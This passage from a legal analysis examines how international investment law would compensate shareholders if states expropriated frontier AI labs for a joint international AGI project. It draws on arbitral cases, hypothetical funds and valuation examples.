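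The two decisions are hard to reconcile, because Venezuela's law in *Tidewater* also ruled out market value. Another tribunal found that Venezuela had acted lawfully when it took ExxonMobil's oil projects in the same 2007 programme. The DTEK tribunal was stricter than any of them and treated non-payment alone as a breach. Two years after the seizure, Crimea had created a compensation scheme, but it guaranteed nothing and excluded utility companies.

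A can largely avoid this uncertainty by promising market value on the day it takes the lab and setting up an independent valuation. A later disagreement about the price is then unlikely to make the expropriation unlawful. It is riskier for A to impose a ban and insist that it is mere regulation, because A would then have no reason to offer compensation.

### The Chorzów Factory rule

The higher measure of compensation comes from a dispute over a nitrogen factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia. Germany and Poland had divided the region, and in a 1922 convention they agreed that Poland would not normally take over German businesses there. Poland took the factory anyway. In *Case Concerning the Factory at Chorzów* (1928), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state must, as far as possible, "wipe-out all the consequences of the illegal act" by restoring the situation that would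 probably have existed without it.

Poland could do this by returning the factory or, if that was impossible, by paying its value at the time of payment, plus compensation for any further loss. The court reasoned that if Poland owed only the value on the date of seizure, it would be no worse off than a state that had expropriated lawfully. Germany and Poland settled before the court fixed a sum.

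Applying this to an investment treaty takes some interpretation, because Poland had no right to take the factory even if it paid, whereas A may take a lab if it meets the treaty's conditions. The court said that a state whose only fault was failing to pay would owe just the value at the time of the taking, plus interest. Breaches of the other conditions are closer to what Poland did.

The *ADC* tribunal made the rule important for modern investors. It held that the treaty's compensation formula covered only lawful expropriations, so customary law applied to Hungary's unlawful one. The airport had become much more valuable since the taking, so the tribunal valued the investment at $76.2 million as of the date of the award.

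The sums were far larger in *Yukos v. Russia* (2014). Russia had used enormous tax demands to bankrupt Yukos, then the country's largest oil company, and most of its assets had gone to state-owned companies. The tribunal let the shareholders choose whether to value their loss at the date of the expropriation, which gave about $22 billion, or at the date of the award, which gave $66.7 billion. It then deducted 25% from the larger figure because Yukos had abused some tax arrangements, which left $50 billion. A government might seek a similar deduction if a lab had broken safety rules before the takeover.

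The *ConocoPhillips* tribunal also supported valuation at the date of the award, according to a report listed on UNCTAD's page about the case.

Under *Yukos*, investors can claim the company's value at the time of the taking or its later value, whichever is higher. The tribunal thought this fair because the investors had not chosen to lose the shares. Brigitte Stern, an arbitrator who dissented on this point in *Quiborax v. Bolivia* (2015), objected to using later events to value property that had been lost earlier. Her objection is especially strong for AI companies, whose values can double or collapse within a year. But without the rule, a government that correctly expected a lab's value to soar could seize it unlawfully, pay the old price years later and keep the gain.

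An unlawful taking does not always lead to a larger award. The DTEK tribunal found that Russia had broken all four conditions but valued the business as of January 2015, because the company had asked only for the market value at that time.

### Restitution

The most complete remedy would be to return the shares, as the arbitrator ordered Libya to return the oil concessions in *Texaco*. Tribunals rarely order this now, and American agreements let the state pay damages instead. A would struggle to give back a working lab after the staff had moved to the project and the weights had been merged into another model. If A had acted because the lab was dangerous, it would presumably rather pay damages than return it.

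Restitution can also mean returning the investor's money. In 2006 Velbay, a Cypriot company in the group that owns the aluminium producer Rusal, paid $71 million for 68% of a Ukrainian aluminium smelter. Ukrainian courts later cancelled the purchase on a ground the prosecutor had never argued, and the shares went to the state in June 2015. The tribunal in *Emergofin B.V. and Velbay Holdings Ltd. v. Ukraine* (ICSID, 2026) found a denial of justice and an expropriation. Mealey's *Dutch Investors Win $71M In Aluminum Action Against Ukraine* (2026) reports that the award dates from 1 May 2026 and that ICSID published it on 29 June.

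Ukraine argued that it owed nothing because the smelter had been losing money and the shares were worthless when it took them. The tribunal replied that market value is only one way to measure a loss. Otherwise a state could confiscate property that had no market value at the time without paying for it. The tribunal ordered Ukraine to return the $71 million.

The tribunal refused to reimburse the $148 million that the investors said they had put into the smelter afterwards. The smelter depended on cheap electricity, and the tribunal had already rejected the claim that Ukraine had to provide it, so the investors had to bear the cost of their own decisions. They also received nothing for a separate 29.5% stake, because they had kept the shares and had only been unable to take part in shareholders' meetings for a time. They had originally claimed more than $1 billion.

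This award could help shareholders when a government destroys a lab's value and later takes the lab. Suppose A lawfully bans frontier training, the lab's shares become almost worthless, and A later seizes them without paying. Compensation at market value would give Fund D very little. Under the reasoning in *Emergofin*, Fund D might recover the $2 billion it paid for its stake.

Other tribunals may hesitate to follow this award. The tribunal wrote that Ukraine had benefited from both the purchase price and the shares, but it also named another company, AvtoVAZ Invest, as the seller, so it is unclear how the price reached the state. An investor who bought a lab's shares on the stock market would have the same difficulty. The tribunal also found no evidence that $71 million was an unfair price in 2006, but Ukraine's argument was about what the shares were worth nine years later.

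### Choosing a valuation method

Treaties require tribunals to find the market value but normally do not specify a method. The investor has to prove its loss, and tribunals exclude hypothetical harm. But once the investor has shown that it lost something valuable, tribunals accept that any figure will involve some estimation.

In *DTEK*, the company wanted $421.2 million and Russia's experts suggested about $126 million. The majority considered five methods and gave each a weight.

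| Method | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing the assets, less wear | $421.2 million | 10% |
| Book value | $164.6 million | 30% |
| Price at a 2012 auction, adjusted | $176.4 million | 30% |
| Stock market price, adjusted | $114.0 million | 10% |
| Discounted cash flow | $259.9 million | 20% |

The weighted average was $207.8 million. Equal weights would have produced about $227 million, 9% more. The majority explained why it preferred some methods, but no calculation could show that book value deserved 30% rather than 20%. IISD's *UNCITRAL tribunal finds Russia liable to pay USD 207.8 million* (2024) notes that the third arbitrator wanted different weights.

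For a listed lab, the market price is usually the best evidence of value, but the DTEK tribunal gave it little weight because only 0.08% of the company's shares changed hands on an average day. Anthropic's shares should trade much more actively, although its flotation raised only about 5% of the company's value. An investor with a small stake, such as Fund B, cannot claim a control premium, so it has less to dispute than a controlling owner.

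**Recent transactions** are the natural evidence of an unlisted lab's value. When a startup raises money, newspapers usually calculate its valuation by multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares. The newest shares often carry special rights, such as being repaid first if the company fails, so ordinary shares may be worth less. The price can also go out of date quickly. The DTEK tribunal used an auction price from almost three years earlier, but had to add the company's debts, a yearly return of 11% and a further 40% because the auction had been for a minority stake and its rules had kept out many bidders. Anthropic's valuation nearly doubled in the six months to November 2026, so even the price from a recent funding round might need a large adjustment.

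**Discounted cash flow** estimates the money a business will earn and reduces future amounts to what they are worth today. If a lab will generate cash of *C* next year, growing at a rate *g* forever, and investors require a return of *r*, its value is *C*/(*r* − *g*). With cash of $20 billion, growth of 8% and a required return of 12%, the lab is worth $500 billion and Fund B's shares are worth $30 billion. Raising the required return to 13% reduces the lab's value to $400 billion and the shares' value to $24 billion. If growth is 9% and the required return stays at 12%, the shares are worth $40 billion. Nobody can predict a lab's growth to within one percentage point, so each side's expert could defend a very different sum.

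Tribunals therefore want evidence that the forecasts are reliable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal in *DTEK* took its conditions from an earlier case, *Rusoro v. Venezuela*. The business should have a financial track record and a detailed plan from before the dispute. Its prices, financing and regulation should be reasonably predictable, and it should be possible to calculate a sensible required return. Krymenergo met most of these conditions, but a frontier lab would struggle to meet several. Its prices may fall sharply when a competitor releases a better model, it may need to raise huge sums for its next data centre, and governments are still deciding how to regulate it.

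Tribunals find documents especially persuasive when they were not prepared for the arbitration. The DTEK tribunal relied on a 2013 valuation by Deloitte, audited accounts and the company's own financial model. An AI lab's stock market filings, board forecasts and loan documents could serve the same purpose. A confident forecast prepared after the seizure would carry much less weight.

**Money invested** is the most cautious measure, and tribunals often use it when a business has not yet earned anything. It can be far below the value of a successful startup. Safe Superintelligence had raised only about $3 billion when it was valued at $32 billion, so its early investors would lose most of their gains under this measure.

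### A mine that never opened

*Tethyan v. Pakistan* (2019) is the main authority for giving such investors more than their money back. Tethyan, a joint venture between the mining companies Barrick Gold and Antofagasta, had spent more than $200 million exploring a copper and gold deposit at Reko Diq in Pakistan. In 2011 the province of Balochistan refused it a mining licence. Tethyan had not produced any copper, but the tribunal used a form of discounted cash flow and awarded about $4.1 billion, almost twenty times what it had spent. Interest brought the compensation to $5.8 billion.

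The tribunal was convinced that the mine would have opened and made a profit. The company had surveyed the deposit thoroughly and completed a feasibility study, copper and gold have world market prices, and the owners had the experience and money to build large mines. On this reasoning, a lack of track record matters less if there is other good evidence of future profits.

The economist Jeffrey Sachs and others attacked the award. The compensation was nearly as large as the $6 billion loan the International Monetary Fund had approved for Pakistan nine days earlier. Critics also objected that the tribunal had valued more than fifty years of production from a mine that had no licence, and had assumed that Pakistan would have agreed to tax and royalty terms still under negotiation.

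Other tribunals have been more cautious. In *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017), a Canadian company claimed $522 million for a silver mine it had not begun to build. It had not shown that it would have obtained the remaining permits or overcome strong local opposition, and the tribunal awarded only the $18 million the company had spent.

A lab without a product is in a weaker position than Tethyan if it has to rely on forecasts, because nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist the way geologists can measure the copper in a deposit. Investors in such a lab can avoid much of this problem if outsiders recently bought its shares. Tribunals distrust speculative profits because an expert hired by the claimant has usually estimated them. A funding round shows what well-informed buyers paid for a chance at those profits, and that price already reflects the risk that there would be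 none.

A state would have a weak defence if it argued that the price reflected a bubble, because the treaty entitles the investor to the price a willing buyer would have paid, even if the buyer would later have regretted it.

### Fund B's claim

Fund B's 6% of the lab is worth $30 billion before A announces the project. The announcement cuts the lab's value from $500 billion to $300 billion, and the value of Fund B's shares to $18 billion. The treaties exclude that fall from the valuation, so the claim starts at $30 billion. Compound interest at 5% a year for five years raises it to 30 × 1.05⁵, or about $38.3 billion.

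| Basis of the claim | Value of the lab | Fund B's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Price after the announcement, which treaties disregard | $300 billion | $18 billion |
| Price before the announcement | $500 billion | $30 billion |
| The same, with five years' interest | $500 billion | $38.3 billion |
| Value at the award, if the taking was unlawful | $800 billion | $48 billion |

A could dispute how much of the fall its announcement caused. If share prices were falling everywhere that week, some of the loss might have happened anyway. Experts usually compare the company with similar ones, but news of a joint project would probably hurt every other lab as well.

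The interest rate also affects the sum. The treaty in *DTEK* specified a bank lending rate plus 1%. The *Emergofin* tribunal chose the yield on five-year US government bonds and excluded interest for the period when the war in Ukraine suspended the case. At 2%, Fund B would receive about $33.1 billion. Venezuela's debt to ConocoPhillips grows at 5.5% a year, compounded annually, until Venezuela pays (BSS/AFP 2019). That adds nearly $480 million in the first year.

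If the taking was unlawful, Fund B could claim 6% of $800 billion, or $48 billion. It would not also receive the five years' interest, because the later value already reflects the delay. Valuing the lab at the date of the award is therefore better for Fund B only if the lab would have been worth more than about $638 billion by then.

Fund B would have to prove that figure for a company that no longer existed in its old form. The Yukos tribunal could use the share prices of other Russian oil companies to estimate what Yukos would have been worth in 2014. But if the joint project had absorbed or closed all the labs in its member states, there might be no comparable company left. A could also argue that the lab would have issued new shares to pay for computing power. If those shares had reduced Fund B's stake to 5.4%, its claim would be $43.2 billion.

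The *Yukos* award of $50 billion, which Russia has not paid, is the largest known award under an investment treaty. The next largest are ConocoPhillips's $8.7 billion, Tethyan's $5.8 billion, and the roughly $5 billion that Russia owes the Ukrainian energy company Naftogaz for property in Crimea. Even without a finding of unlawfulness, Fund B's $38.3 billion would be more than four times the *ConocoPhillips* award. With the same interest, Fund D's $10 billion would grow to $12.8 billion, which would also exceed the *ConocoPhillips* award. Fund B and Fund D together own 8% of one lab, while the Yukos claimants owned about 70% of Russia's largest oil company.

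## Who is liable when several states or an organisation act together

Suppose State A founds the joint project with eight other governments, their treaty orders the takeover of the lab, and a new international organisation receives the lab's weights, staff and chips. State E, one of the partners, voted for the takeover and paid for some of the project's data centres. Fund B's and Fund D's investment treaties bind neither State E nor the organisation, because each treaty contains only A's promises about investments in A.

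### The state that carries out the taking

Under the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state is responsible for an act that breaches one of its international obligations and is attributable to it, usually because its legislature, ministers, police or other officials carried it out. If state A's parliament transfers the shares and its police collect the servers, the taking is attributable to state A, regardless of who uses the servers afterwards.

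A could not use the project's founding treaty as a defence. Fund D's home state never signed that treaty, so the treaty cannot reduce what A had already promised that state. The commission's commentary also rejects any defence of "superior orders" for states.

In *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), Ireland impounded an aircraft leased by a Turkish airline because a European Community regulation required it to. The European Court of Human Rights held that Ireland was still accountable for its own officials' actions in Ireland. According to the United Nations' *Responsibility of international organizations*, Ireland won only because the Community protected fundamental rights at least as well as the European Convention did. A new AI project might have no comparable courts, so the states taking part might not be able to rely on the same defence.

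*Electrabel v. Hungary* is more useful to A. The tribunal held that Hungary was not liable for doing what a binding decision of the European Commission required. But the European Union was a party to the energy treaty on which Electrabel relied, whereas the joint project would not be a party to Fund D's treaty. A would also have helped to write the order it was obeying.

### Partners that help, direct or coerce

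Under Article 16 of the 2001 articles, a state that knowingly helps another to commit a wrongful act is responsible for its help, but only if the act would also have been wrongful had the helper committed it. State E knew about the takeover and paid towards it. It is harder to show that the takeover would have been wrongful if E had carried it out, because A's treaty with Fund D's home state does not bind E. Even if E has its own treaty with that country, that treaty would normally protect only investments in E's territory, and the lab is in A.

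The customary duty to compensate foreigners does bind E. If A took the shares without paying, Fund D's government could accuse E of assisting a breach of customary law. Fund D could not take that claim to arbitration itself. If E's money had contributed only a little to the takeover, E would owe only a small part of the loss.

Under Article 17, a state that directs and controls another state in committing a wrongful act is responsible for the whole act. The commentary requires actual domination over the wrongful conduct, not just influence or general oversight. In the *Heirs of the Duc de Guise* case, a Franco-Italian commission held Italy responsible for requisitioning property in Sicily during the Allied occupation, because no Allied commander had called for the requisition. The Allies' power to intervene did not matter because they had not used it.

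Coercion, under Article 18, is the only route to liability that is open even if the coercing state has no treaty obligation of its own. During the First World War, Romania destroyed an American company's oil facilities as Germany prepared to invade. The United States first sent its claim to Britain, arguing that Britain had compelled Romania, a weaker ally, to destroy them. Britain replied that it had used only "persuasion and good counsel".

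Governments could have the same argument about an AI project. Forethought suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from the United States unless it joined the project. This pressure would be coercion only if it left the United States no effective choice.

If several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 allows an injured state to make a claim against each of them. The injured state cannot recover more than its loss, and a state that pays keeps any right it has to claim a contribution from the others. The article does not establish joint and several liability, under which each debtor owes the whole sum, but states can agree to it in a treaty. For example, under the convention on damage from space objects, a state injured by the collision of two other states' satellites can claim full compensation from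 either one. The two states then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can determine the fault.

### The Channel Tunnel arbitration

Two private companies, together known as Eurotunnel, built the Channel Tunnel under a 1986 concession from France and Britain. In 1999 France opened a hostel for migrants at Sangatte, close to the tunnel's French terminal. Migrants began breaking into the terminal at night to reach England, and the companies counted 50,345 interceptions there in 2001. They claimed about £30 million from the two governments for failing to protect the tunnel.

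In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Partial Award* (2007), the tribunal rejected two companies' argument that each government was liable for whatever the other did. The concession made the companies jointly and severally liable to the governments. The companies had asked the governments to accept the same liability in return, but the governments had refused.

Britain argued that it had done nothing wrong, because the hostel, the terminal and the police were all in France. Most of the tribunal disagreed. The two governments had set up an Intergovernmental Commission to supervise the tunnel on their behalf, and its decisions needed the agreement of both, so its failure to act was a failure by both governments. The tribunal added that Britain benefited most from security at the terminal and had not consistently opposed French policy.

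The *Dissenting Opinion of Lord Millett* would have cleared Britain of all liability except for the cost of detaining and removing migrants, which Britain had charged to the companies. The majority held both governments liable but left the amount of compensation, and any division of it between them, to a later phase. The award is therefore good authority for holding two states responsible for a joint body, but it gives no formula for dividing compensation between them.

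If the AI project's founders ran it through a similar commission, State E could not avoid responsibility just because the lab was in State A. A founder that had consistently opposed the takeover might have a better defence.

Both governments had signed Eurotunnel's concession and agreed to arbitrate, an advantage Fund D lacks. The tribunal observed that joint and several liability matters most when one debtor is insolvent or cannot be sued. Neither was true of France or Britain. Fund D probably could not sue any of A's partners, so it would gain much more than Eurotunnel would have from a rule that made A liable for the whole loss.

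### Acting through a separate organisation

The founders might prefer an organisation with its own legal personality, meaning it can own property and owe money in its own name. The Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* allow such an organisation to have non-state members, so selling equity to companies need not change the project's status.

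Membership alone does not make a state liable for an organisation's wrongs. The International Tin Council, which tried to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985. The English courts refused to make its member governments pay its creditors. Under Article 62 of the 2011 articles, members are responsible if they accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led it to rely on them. An arbitration panel found such reliance in a dispute between Westland, a British helicopter maker, and an arms organisation founded by four Arab states. A cloud company that signed a contract with the AI project might make a similar argument, but Fund D could not, because it bought its shares in the lab before the project existed.

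A state also does not become responsible merely by voting under the organisation's rules, although it must still respect its own treaties when it votes. Article 61 deals with a state that uses an organisation to avoid them. As the United Nations commentary explains, an investor would have to establish three things:

- The organisation has powers in an area that the state's obligation covers.
- The state caused the organisation to act.
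- The act would have broken the obligation if the state had done it itself.

Fund D would need Article 61 if A gave the project authority over all frontier models and the project's staff then copied the lab's weights and shut down its training. Article 61 does not require the organisation to have broken any obligation of its own, so it would not matter that no BIT binds the organisation. Fund D would not need the article if A's own police seized the servers.

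The word "circumvents" in Article 61 implies that the state intended to avoid its obligation. A would answer that it created the project to prevent a catastrophe and that the shareholders' losses were a side effect. Minutes showing that A moved the decision to the project after its lawyers warned of treaty claims would seriously damage that defence. Without such evidence, Fund D might do better to challenge A's own decision to give the project power over the lab, which is an act of A whether or not Article 61 applies.

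Article 61 is also less firmly established as law than the basic rules on state responsibility. The UN General Assembly only "took note" of the 2011 articles, according to *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations*, and no known investment award relies on Article 61. Many of the articles closely follow the rules for states, but Pellet (2013), in *International Organizations Are Definitely Not States*, warns against drawing an analogy between organisations and states too easily. Pellet had been one of France's lawyers in the Eurotunnel case.

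### Consent, immunity and absent states

Fund B and Fund D can take A to arbitration under A's treaties, but no tribunal could hear their claims against State E, because E has not consented to arbitrate over a lab in A. This changes if E seizes something on its own territory, such as a data centre the lab owns there, because E is then an ordinary host state.

It would be even harder to bring a claim against the project itself. It could not join the ICSID convention, which is open only to states, and it would not be party to any BIT. An investor could arbitrate against the project only if the project agreed, perhaps in a contract. Its founders would probably also give it immunity from their national courts.

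The European Court of Human Rights considered this kind of immunity in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Two men who worked at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt wanted German courts to recognise them as its employees, but the agency was immune. The court held that states could not escape their obligations under the Convention simply by giving tasks to an organisation and making it immune. But it found no violation, mainly because the men had a reasonable alternative in the agency's appeals board.

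Britain, Germany and the Netherlands are founders in MacAskill's plan and parties to the Convention. If the project had its headquarters in one of them, a shareholder with no other remedy could argue that the project's immunity was unlawful. Fund D's right to arbitrate against A might count as a reasonable alternative to suing the project. Company C has no such right, so it would have a stronger argument than Fund D, unless A's courts or the project offered it a fair hearing.

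American law may give the project less immunity. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that organisations covered by the general US immunity statute have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which does not cover many commercial activities. A project that sold access to its models might therefore need stronger protection in its founding treaty.

A tribunal must also avoid ruling on the legal responsibility of a state that is not a party to the case. The rule comes from *Monetary Gold* (1954), in which Italy claimed gold belonging to Albania as compensation for Albania's seizure of a largely Italian-owned bank. The International Court of Justice refused to decide the claim because it would first have had to decide whether Albania had acted unlawfully, and Albania was not a party.

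The rule did not bar *Nauru v. Australia* (1992), in which Nauru sued Australia alone over the damage from phosphate mining. Australia had administered Nauru on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand. The court let the case proceed because it could rule on Australia's duties without first judging the other two governments, even though the ruling might have implications for them.

Fund D's claim against A resembles Nauru's, because the tribunal can examine A's statute and promises without ruling on anyone else's. A claim against E alone for helping A would look more like *Monetary Gold*, because E's responsibility would depend on A having broken the law. So even if E somehow agreed to arbitrate, Fund D would be wise to include A in the case.

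### A project with a 52% shareholder

MacAskill's plan gives the United States 52% of the votes, and ordinary decisions need only a simple majority. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the aim as letting the United States "call the shots day to day". Major decisions, including choosing the lab that builds the models and enforcing the project's rules, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

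If the lab is American, the United States is the host state and would be liable for its own acts whatever its share of the votes. Its majority matters under Article 61, where an investor must show that the United States caused the project to act. That is easy to show for an ordinary decision, which the United States can pass alone. It can block a major decision but not force one through, so the investor would need more, such as evidence that American officials proposed the takeover and recruited the other five founders.

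Suppose the project decides to absorb a British lab and Parliament passes the necessary law. A Singaporean shareholder could then take Britain to arbitration under the 1975 treaty between Britain and Singapore and claim its full loss, even though Britain would own less than 2% of the project if the eight smaller founders had equal stakes. The shareholder could not use Singapore's agreement with the United States, because the lab is not in the United States.

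Singapore's government could still accuse the United States of directing Britain. American votes under the project's rules would not normally prove that. Direct orders to British ministers, or American officials supervising the seizure, would be much better evidence.

### Whether State A pays alone

In the worked example, A would probably owe Fund B and Fund D the whole $40 billion, before interest. Fund B's home state is a partner in the project, but an investment treaty gives Fund B no claim against its own government. A tribunal would not reduce the award against A on the ground that other governments had also wanted the takeover.

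A would then want its partners to contribute. Article 47 preserves any existing right to contribution but does not create one, and A would have trouble finding another basis for it. The partners could argue that A had broken its own treaties and they had broken none. A would also need a court with jurisdiction over them.

Australia settled Nauru's case for A$107 million in 1993, and Britain and New Zealand later agreed to voluntary contributions of A$12 million each. The three countries had governed Nauru together, but Australia bore more than three-quarters of the cost.

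If A held 52% of the project and the other shareholders agreed to pay in proportion to their equity, A would pay $20.8 billion and they would pay $19.2 billion. Without an agreement, A could end up paying the full $40 billion while owning only 52% of the project. The other shareholders have the most reason to agree before A hands over the weights.

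## Settling investors' claims in the project's founding treaty

State A and its partners could use the joint project's founding treaty to limit investors' claims before anyone expropriates a lab. Forethought's draft treaty has no article on compensation, so the founders would have to write one. They could terminate the investment treaties between them, agree on how tribunals should interpret those treaties, give up their investors' claims for a fixed sum, or send the claims to a special commission.

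### Ending or suspending treaties between members

Two states can end a BIT whenever both agree. If the project absorbed only American labs, its founders would have few agreements to cancel. Of the eight founders besides the United States in MacAskill's plan, only South Korea has an agreement that lets its investors take the US government to arbitration.

Sunset clauses make a treaty's protection harder to cancel. Such a clause clearly stops one government from avoiding claims by leaving the treaty just before it seizes something. If both governments want to end the protection, the clause's wording matters, because some clauses apply however the treaty ends and others apply only when one party gives notice. Careful governments first delete the sunset clause by amendment and then end the treaty, as the Czech Republic did with several other EU countries.

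The wording of a treaty can decide a claim. TC Energy, a Canadian pipeline company, claimed more than $15 billion from the United States, which had cancelled its Keystone XL permit in January 2021. The company relied on the USMCA's temporary exception for older investments. In 2024 the tribunal dismissed the case, holding that the exception covered only breaches committed while NAFTA was in force.

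Members could also suspend a treaty only for measures that the project requires. If the United States and South Korea barred arbitration over those measures, Samsung would lose its treaty claim over its Anthropic shares but keep its protection for its chip factory in Texas.

### Whose rights the members would be cancelling

If a treaty's promises belong to the investor's home state, that state can presumably give them up, but it is less clear that two governments can take them away if they belong to the investor. Two tribunals disagreed about whom such promises belong to in disputes over a Mexican tax on soft drinks.

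Mexico believed that the United States was breaking NAFTA by keeping out Mexican sugar and blocking the panel that should have heard the complaint. From January 2002 it taxed drinks that contained any sweetener except cane sugar, which hurt American companies making corn syrup in Mexico. When they sued, Mexico called the tax a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. A countermeasure excuses only the breach of duties owed to the state that broke the law first, so the defence depended partly on whether the companies were enforcing their own rights or those of the United States.

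In *Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico* (2007), an ICSID tribunal held that Mexico owed its investment obligations under NAFTA only to the United States, and that the investors had just a procedural right to start an arbitration. Mexico still lost, because it had adopted the tax at issue to protect its sugar industry and the tax was disproportionate.

In *Corn Products v. Mexico* (2008), a different ICSID tribunal held that investors have substantive rights of their own. It noted that the home state does not control the case or receive the compensation, and that an investor may argue against its own government's reading of the treaty. Mexico therefore could not use a countermeasure against the United States to defeat the company's claim.

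*Corn Products* has the better argument that investors hold the rights directly, and *Globalization-Driven Innovation* (2014), which reviews these cases, concludes the same. But that does not settle whether the treaty parties can change those rights together, since Mexico had acted alone. Mexico's lawyers pointed out that the United States and Canada had used their softwood lumber agreement to suspend investors' right to bring NAFTA claims.

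Timing probably matters more than either theory. If the members cancel their treaties before A takes the lab, Fund B loses a promise of future protection. If they cancel them afterwards, they are trying to erase a debt that A already owes, and on the reasoning in *Corn Products* the right to collect that debt belongs to Fund B.

Cancellation is hardest once Fund B has filed a claim. Even the *Archer Daniels* tribunal, which took a narrow view of investors' rights, held that a state cannot revoke its treaty offer to arbitrate and that an investor accepts the offer by filing. A and Fund B then have their own arbitration agreement, to which Fund B's government is not a party. Under the ICSID convention, neither side can unilaterally withdraw its consent once both have given it.

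### What happened when EU states tried this

In March 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Achmea* that an arbitration clause in a treaty between two member states was incompatible with EU law. Twenty-three member states responded with the *Agreement for the termination of Bilateral Investment Treaties between the Member States* (2020), which ended their mutual BITs and expressly cancelled the sunset clauses, including those of treaties that had already ended.

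The agreement treated investors differently depending on when they had filed:

- **Cases already finished by the date of the judgment** stayed closed, and investors generally kept what they had won.
- **Cases still pending from before that date** could go to settlement talks under an impartial facilitator. Investors could also go to a national court, even after the usual time limit, if they gave up their treaty claims.
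- **Cases filed on or after that date** had no valid basis, although the states signed the agreement more than two years later.

Members also promised to ask courts to annul awards in the affected cases. They ratified the agreement at different times. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement for the termination of bilateral investment treaties between the member states* shows that it took effect for Denmark in August 2020 but for Belgium only in August 2022. An urgent joint project might not be able to wait two years for all its members to ratify.

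Most tribunals refused to drop their cases. In *Magyar Farming v. Hungary* (2019), Hungary relied on a declaration by EU governments that such arbitration clauses were invalid. The tribunal held that the declaration could not undo consent that a British investor had already accepted.

The 2020 agreement left out the Energy Charter Treaty, which covers energy investments and has members outside the EU. The Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that this treaty's arbitration clause did not apply between EU members either. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022) acknowledged that many tribunals had accepted such cases.

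EU governments then negotiated the *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026). According to a draft from the European Union, the clause "could not in the past, and cannot now or in the future" support these claims. The governments presented the agreement as explaining what the treaty had always meant, so it would apply to old cases as well as new ones.

National courts have disagreed about these claims. Sweden's Supreme Court treats awards between EU members as invalid, but in 2024 Switzerland's highest court upheld a French energy company's award against Spain. A project's members could therefore get different results depending on where the tribunal had its legal seat. Unlike EU governments, they would also have no common court whose rulings bind national judges, and no shared body of law that still protects investors after the treaties end.

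### Agreeing on what the treaties mean

In a joint interpretation, the members leave the treaty in force but set out how tribunals should read it. For example, they could agree that a ban on private frontier training is not indirect expropriation if it applies to every lab.

American investment agreements generally make joint interpretations by the member governments binding on tribunals. In 2001, while several cases were pending, the three NAFTA governments issued an interpretation limiting fair and equitable treatment to the minimum standard under customary international law. Most tribunals followed it, though the tribunal in *Pope & Talbot v. Canada* thought it looked more like an amendment than an interpretation.

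Under an older BIT without such a provision, a tribunal only has to take the governments' agreement into account. The *Corn Products* tribunal gave no weight to the NAFTA governments' later conduct because that conduct did not show that they agreed on the exact question in dispute. In *Sanum v. Laos*, China and Laos stated in an exchange of letters that their treaty did not cover Macau. Singapore's Court of Appeal gave the letters little weight because the governments had written them after the dispute began.

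An interpretation could help A defend a ban, because the line between regulation and expropriation is unclear. It would be much less useful for defending a takeover, because no reasonable reading of "expropriation" excludes a statute that transfers all of a lab's shares to the government.

### Giving up claims for a fixed sum

Governments used lump-sum agreements to settle claims from many of the large nationalisations after the Second World War. The owners' home state took up its citizens' claims, negotiated a single payment, and released the nationalising government from all the claims. It then divided the money among the owners.

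In the United States, the Foreign Claims Settlement Commission decides how much each owner lost. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Claims Settlement Commission of the United States* explains that the commission sometimes does this before there is any money to pay claims, so that the government knows how much to ask for. U.S. Department of Justice figures show that the results varied widely.

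| Claims against | Losses recognised, before interest | Fund | Payment to owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia (first programme) | $18.4 million | $17.0 million | 91% |
| Soviet Union | $70.5 million | $8.7 million | $1,000 plus 9.7% |
| China | $196.9 million | $80.5 million | $1,000 plus 39% |
| East Germany | $77.9 million | $102.0 million | 100%, plus about half the interest |
| Vietnam | $99.5 million | $203.5 million | 100%, plus 80% of the interest |
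| Cuba (first programme) | $1.85 billion | None | Nothing |

Owners with claims against Poland, Hungary and Romania received between 33% and 38%. These percentages overstate the value of late settlements because they don't account for the delay. China agreed in 1979 to pay for property it had begun taking in 1949, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs* shows that it paid in instalments until 1984. An American who lost $1 million in 1949 would have received about $390,000. At 5% interest, the loss would have grown to about $4.3 million by 1979, so the payment would have covered roughly 9% of it.

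At the Chinese rate of 39%, Fund B would receive about $11.7 billion for shares worth $30 billion. Its government might accept that for the sake of the project, since it would not bear the loss itself. But in most post-war settlements, governments gave up claims that the owners could not pursue on their own. Fund B can take A to arbitration, so it has little reason to accept 39%, and it might sue its own government for giving up the rest of its claim.

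### The Algiers Accords

In January 1981 the United States and Iran moved thousands of private claims into a new tribunal. Militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the United States had frozen Iranian assets. American companies were suing Iran in American courts and had attached some of those assets as security. The two governments ended the crisis under the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), in which the United States promised to stop the lawsuits, cancel the attachments and send the claims to binding arbitration.

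The new court, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague, has nine arbitrators, and each government chooses three. Claimants had until 19 January 1982 to file. The U.S. Department of State's *Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal* reports about 4,700 private American claims and more than $2.5 billion in awards. In 1990 the governments took the remaining claims of under $250,000 out of the tribunal and settled them for a lump sum. Those claimants eventually received all their principal and about 35% of the interest.

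Claimants could rely on payment because Iran's money secured it. The United States moved about $8 billion of Iranian assets into escrow when the governments signed, and another $2 billion that August, of which $1 billion went into a security account for paying awards. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million.

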